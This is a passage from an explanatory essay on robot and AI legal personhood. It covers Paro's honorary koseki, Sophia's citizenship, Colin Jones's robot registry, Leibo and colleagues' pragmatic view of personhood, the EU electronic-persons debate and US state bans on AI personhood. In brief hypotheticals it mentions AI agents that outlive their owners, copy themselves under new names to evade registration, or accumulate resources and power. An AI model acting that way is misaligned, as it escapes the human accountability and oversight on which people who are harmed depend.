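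The difference in form also makes the charge of honouring robots ahead of people fit the Saudi case better than Nanto's. In both countries nationality normally comes through a parent, and in Shaikh's case it would have had to come through the father. Nanto's document imitated the ordinary Japanese rule by giving Paro a Japanese father. The Saudi government ignored its own rule for a machine with no parents, while applying it to a Saudi woman's daughter. It could also have changed that rule, whereas Nanto had no power to give a zainichi Korean a koseki. Koreans in Japan could at least apply to naturalise.

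The charge fits Sophia best. It fits Paro as a complaint about tact, which was stronger in 2010 because foreign residents could not yet get even a resident certificate. It hardly fits Mirai, because by 2017 a long-term foreign resident of Shibuya could get a real certificate, while the chatbot had only an honorary one.

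## What does symbolic status imply for the legal personhood of AI?

Symbolic status implies very little for legal personhood, because neither Paro's special koseki nor Sophia's title gave its holder any right or duty that a court could enforce. In practice, the dispute over AI personhood is mostly about who pays when a machine does harm. Paro's koseki did name a human who appeared to be responsible for it, and Colin Jones, the Kyoto law professor, has worked out what a register that actually made someone responsible might look like.

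### A bundle of rights and duties

A company can own a building, sign a contract, sue and be sued, but it can't vote or marry. Lawmakers gave it only the parts of personhood needed for commerce. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society can take apart and reassemble for each kind of entity, and they propose doing this for some AI systems.

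They give two precedents. Maritime law lets a claimant sue a ship itself, because its owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If nobody appears to defend the ship, a court can seize and sell it. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person to recognize the local Māori view of it as an ancestor. Nobody had to believe that the ship or the river was conscious. The ship's legal status consists mainly of liabilities, while the river's consists mainly of protections.

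Legal personhood is separate from citizenship and does not require a koseki entry. Toyota is a legal person and has no koseki, and the same is true of zainichi Koreans who keep their Korean nationality. A koseki entry would also be an odd way to create legal personhood, since the register records people whom the law already recognises as persons.

Paro has none of the bundle of rights and duties that make up legal personhood. It can't own property, make a contract or sue its manufacturer, and an injured user can't sue it. But the koseki did give it a name and link it to a person. This bears on what Leibo and colleagues call "addressability", the need for a stable way to identify an entity before anyone can hold it to an obligation.

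Robertson wrote in a 2014 article that the mayor of Nanto granted the koseki to one particular Paro on 7 November 2010, and that it recorded a birth date of 17 September 2004. The November date in Kathleen McCoy's report of Robertson's later talk was therefore probably the date of the grant, not the birthday. If Robertson is right, Nanto singled out one machine, which Hanson Robotics declined to do with Sophia.

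### Jones's robot registry

Jones circulated a draft of *The Robot Koseki* in 2018 and published it in the *Journal of Business & Technology Law* in 2019. The draft doesn't discuss Paro. It begins with legal scholars' disagreement over what a robot is. Only some definitions require a body, and one requires a likeness to humans. Jones thinks none would let an official decide reliably whether a given machine is a robot.

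Jones proposes that a robot should legally be whatever is in the register. Two identical machines could then differ in status because only one was registered. We Robot's *Using The Robot Koseki* (2019), a summary for a robot law conference, accepts that such a definition might be "arbitrary". The koseki draws a similarly sharp line between Japanese people and everyone else. Jones doesn't defend treating humans this way, but he wants a robot registry to discriminate so that makers have a reason to meet its standards.

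Each entry in the robot registry would give the machine a number and identify its maker, programmer, owner and, where useful, user. The programmer is the hardest to identify, because a robot may run open-source code or receive new software after its sale. Jones suggests that "gatekeeper" may be a better word, meaning whoever is presumed responsible for letting the code run. He is unsure whether a company should be able to fill any of these roles, since companies exist partly to limit liability. To qualify for registration, a robot might also need a remote off switch, regular software updates and a "black box" recorder.

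The people named in the entry would stand in for parents. Jones wants the law to treat robots as "perpetual children", who act on their own but always have someone to answer for them. A registered owner would normally remain liable until a new owner took over the entry. An owner could shift the burden of proof by producing evidence that the robot had been hacked or stolen.

Registration would bring rewards. For example, Jones suggests that the people behind a registered robot might be liable only for negligence, while those behind an unregistered one would be liable even without fault. Recordings made by a registered home robot could have constitutional protection from searches, and public buildings could admit only registered robots. Jones thinks industry could start the system without waiting for legislation, though he worries that companies would design a system that hides liability.

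He gives personhood only a few lines. He suggests that a robot that became self-aware might reach "adulthood" and move to a higher register or leave registration altogether, as grown children can leave their parents' koseki. He hopes this will remain science fiction. In his last footnote, he discloses that he has applied for a patent on a robot registry system, so he stood to gain if the idea were adopted.

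Much of the scheme doesn't need the koseki. A British research council's *Principles of Robotics* suggested in 2011 that robots might have a licence and register like those for cars, so that an injured person would know whom to approach first. Jones replies that car registers assume a human driver, and that a car's owner is unlikely to be liable for someone else's driving. But a legislature could add a programmer's name and a liability rule to a car-style register without borrowing from Japanese family law, which lawmakers elsewhere may find a strange model.

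Holding robot owners liable in the way parents are would also help victims less than it seems to. Under the American rule that Jones cites, parents must take reasonable care to control a child if they know they can and know, or should know, that they need to. An owner who was completely surprised by a robot's behaviour could therefore escape liability, and surprising behaviour is a large part of why people want special laws for robots.

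Leibo and colleagues doubt that requiring a responsible owner can work for every AI system. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Other owners might hide behind anonymous companies. This is a serious problem for software, but less so for the robots Jones mostly has in mind, because someone has to house, charge and repair them.

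### A care robot drops a resident

Suppose a lifting robot in a Japanese care home drops a resident, who breaks her hip and incurs ¥20 million in medical costs and other losses. The robot had adjusted its grip through experience, and nobody can find a fault in it.

Under Japan's Product Liability Act, the manufacturer must pay if a defect caused the injury, even if the manufacturer was careful. But the resident has to prove the defect, which is hard if the robot learned the movement after delivery. The manufacturer may also argue that nobody could have known of the danger when it supplied the robot. The resident can sue the home too, for careless supervision or for breaking its contract to look after her safely. The home or its insurer is probably her best chance of compensation. If she can prove neither a defect nor a failure by the home, she may have to bear the loss herself.

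With Jones's registry, she could use the robot's number to find out who made, programmed and owned it. The black box might show whether a software update had changed the grip. But she could still lose her case. If registration reduced everyone's liability to negligence, as in Jones's example, and nobody had been negligent, she could end up worse off than under a law that makes manufacturers pay for defects regardless of fault. Compulsory insurance that paid without proof of fault would solve her problem. Jones mentions a certificate of insurance as a possible optional or mandatory entry, and whether it is mandatory matters more to this resident than anything else in the register.

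If the robot were a legal person, the resident could sue it directly, but it would have no money unless the law required someone to provide it. Leibo and colleagues point to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner could set aside for a slave's business dealings and that capped the owner's liability. They suggest that AI agents could similarly be required to hold capital or insurance. Suppose the home or the manufacturer has put ¥5 million into a fund for this robot, and the resident is owed ¥20 million. If she can sue only the robot, she will be ¥15 million short, less any money from selling the robot. If she can also sue the home for the rest, the robot's personhood makes little difference.

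### The European proposal for "electronic persons"

In February 2017, eight months before Sophia received citizenship, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. It listed this long-term option alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The same resolution called for an EU-wide register of advanced robots, which Jones thought was acceptable but limited.

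The Commission never proposed a status of electronic person, and more than 150 experts in robotics, law and related fields signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. In October 2020 Parliament itself concluded, in a resolution on AI liability, that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they do can nearly always be traced to someone who built, deployed or interfered with them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't create electronic persons, but it does require companies to register many high-risk AI systems in a database.

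Joanna Bryson, the critic of Sophia's citizenship, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against creating electronic persons in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accepted that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, but thought it would be a mistake because people could use the robot to avoid paying for harm, and the robot's victims would have no good way to hold it to account.

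Existing legal persons cause this problem too. The International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that traded tin to support its price, ran out of money in 1985. Its creditors sued the member states, and in 1989 Britain's highest court held that the states didn't have to pay, because the debts belonged to the council. A robot that was a legal person with few assets could protect its owner from creditors in the same way.

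Supporters of limited personhood say that the law can require those assets. Leibo and colleagues also cite an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that an AI system without property has nothing to lose, so the threat of a fine can't deter it. A fine can deter a system that owns property only if the system's behaviour responds to the prospect of losing money, which is more plausible for a trading agent than for a lifting robot.

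Leibo and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI agent, unlike a ship under arrest, might copy itself and start again under a new name. They therefore want registration that is hard to evade, and sketch two designs. One gives each agent a permanent identity, tied to its human operator if it has one. The other, loosely inspired by Confucian ethics, identifies an agent by its relationships, so a registrar would ask who created it and who had agreed to supervise it. The second design is close to Jones's robot registry, although Jones wants to keep robots as children and Leibo and colleagues are willing to make some of them persons.

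They also warn that widening the category of persons could lower the status of human beings, a concern Robertson shares. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that personhood might let AI systems legally accumulate resources and power. For a care robot with a known owner, compulsory insurance compensates victims without these risks. The case for limited personhood is stronger for software that has no owner, though someone would still have to fund it in advance to cover any harm it did.

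### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. According to the Forum post, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to do so since 2022, and four of the bills have become law.

| State | Status of the measure |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024, with a court challenge pending in June 2026 |
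| Tennessee | Signed by the governor in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, but not enacted |
| Ohio | Still in a House committee in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Proposed in September 2026 |

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) records the governor's signature, which agrees with the Forum post. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action on Oklahoma's bill after 21 April. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the sponsor, Cody Maynard, hopes to bring back some of his ideas in new bills.

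Ohio's bill had three hearings in October and November 2025 and none in the following months, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. It belongs to the 2025–2026 session, so it will lapse at the end of December unless both chambers pass it. The Kentucky proposal, from Democrat Adrielle Camuel, would also stop defendants from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

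*Idaho Legislation* shows that the state's short provision denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", while preserving the status of companies. Ohio's bill would go much further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business, as Strohacker (2025) explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*.

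Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that American law may already allow software to run a limited liability company without continuing human involvement. An AI system could then use the company's legal personhood without having any of its own. The ban on business leadership in Ohio's bill seems to address this possibility, whereas Idaho's exception for companies may leave it open.

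Supporters of the measures have mixed motives, including religious belief, human accountability and child safety, according to the Forum post. Maynard said AI should have no more rights than "a hammer" and mentioned people trying to marry AI companions, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review article and runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, objects that none of the measures has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review.

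Rost's objection is persuasive when applied to declarations about consciousness, because a legislature can't settle that question by voting on it, and the law can make companies pay for harm their products cause without answering it. The objection is weaker when applied to bans on personhood, because personhood is a legal status that a later legislature could grant by repealing the ban. These laws would also do little for the resident with the broken hip, who could sue the home and the manufacturer, as she can now, but would still have to prove her case.

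### Do symbolic grants lead to real rights?

One view is that honorary titles get people used to robots as members of society and so prepare the way for real rights. There is some evidence that beliefs are changing. Robertson wrote in 2014 that press coverage of Paro's koseki had been favourable, and that some roboticists and politicians increasingly supported citizenship for robots. The academic literature on robot rights now includes claims that Paro was the first robot citizen, ahead of Sophia, and that a Japanese household can legally adopt a robot. Both claims are almost certainly wrong, but they show how easily people can mistake an honorary document for a legal precedent.

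Sophia's title also prompted discussion of robot law. *Citizen Sophia*, a 2017 article in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, used it to argue that the United States was late in regulating robots, and praised the European Parliament for taking up questions such as liability. The article called for regulating robots, which is different from giving them rights.

The best evidence that a symbolic document can have practical effects is the certificates that some Japanese municipalities issue to same-sex couples. Jones notes that these confer no legal rights, but in Sapporo, which began issuing them in 2017, they helped couples receive life insurance payments and family discounts on mobile phones. However, the couples wanted these benefits and could use their certificates to ask for them. Paro can't ask for anything, and nobody is known to have used its koseki to claim something on its behalf.

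The other view, that the grants are publicity without legal consequence, fits the record better. Sixteen years after Nanto's gesture and nine after Saudi Arabia's, no robot is known to have gained an enforceable right from either. The American laws deny AI legal personhood, and the reasons reported for them don't include Paro or Sophia.

A grant of rights with real legal force did provoke opposition. In November 2024 voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later a state representative introduced a bill to deny legal status to nonhuman entities, including AI, weather and astronomical objects, according to The Regulatory Review.

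Nobody seems to have surveyed public opinion before and after a grant of symbolic status, so such grants could still change attitudes slowly. This may be more likely when the AI system has official work to do. In 2025 Albania's government said it had appointed an AI agent as minister for public procurement, which Leibo and colleagues see as a sign that people may trust a machine to be less corrupt than a politician. If such a system influences who wins public contracts, it can affect people's interests without being a legal person, and a company that loses a contract will want to know which human it can sue.
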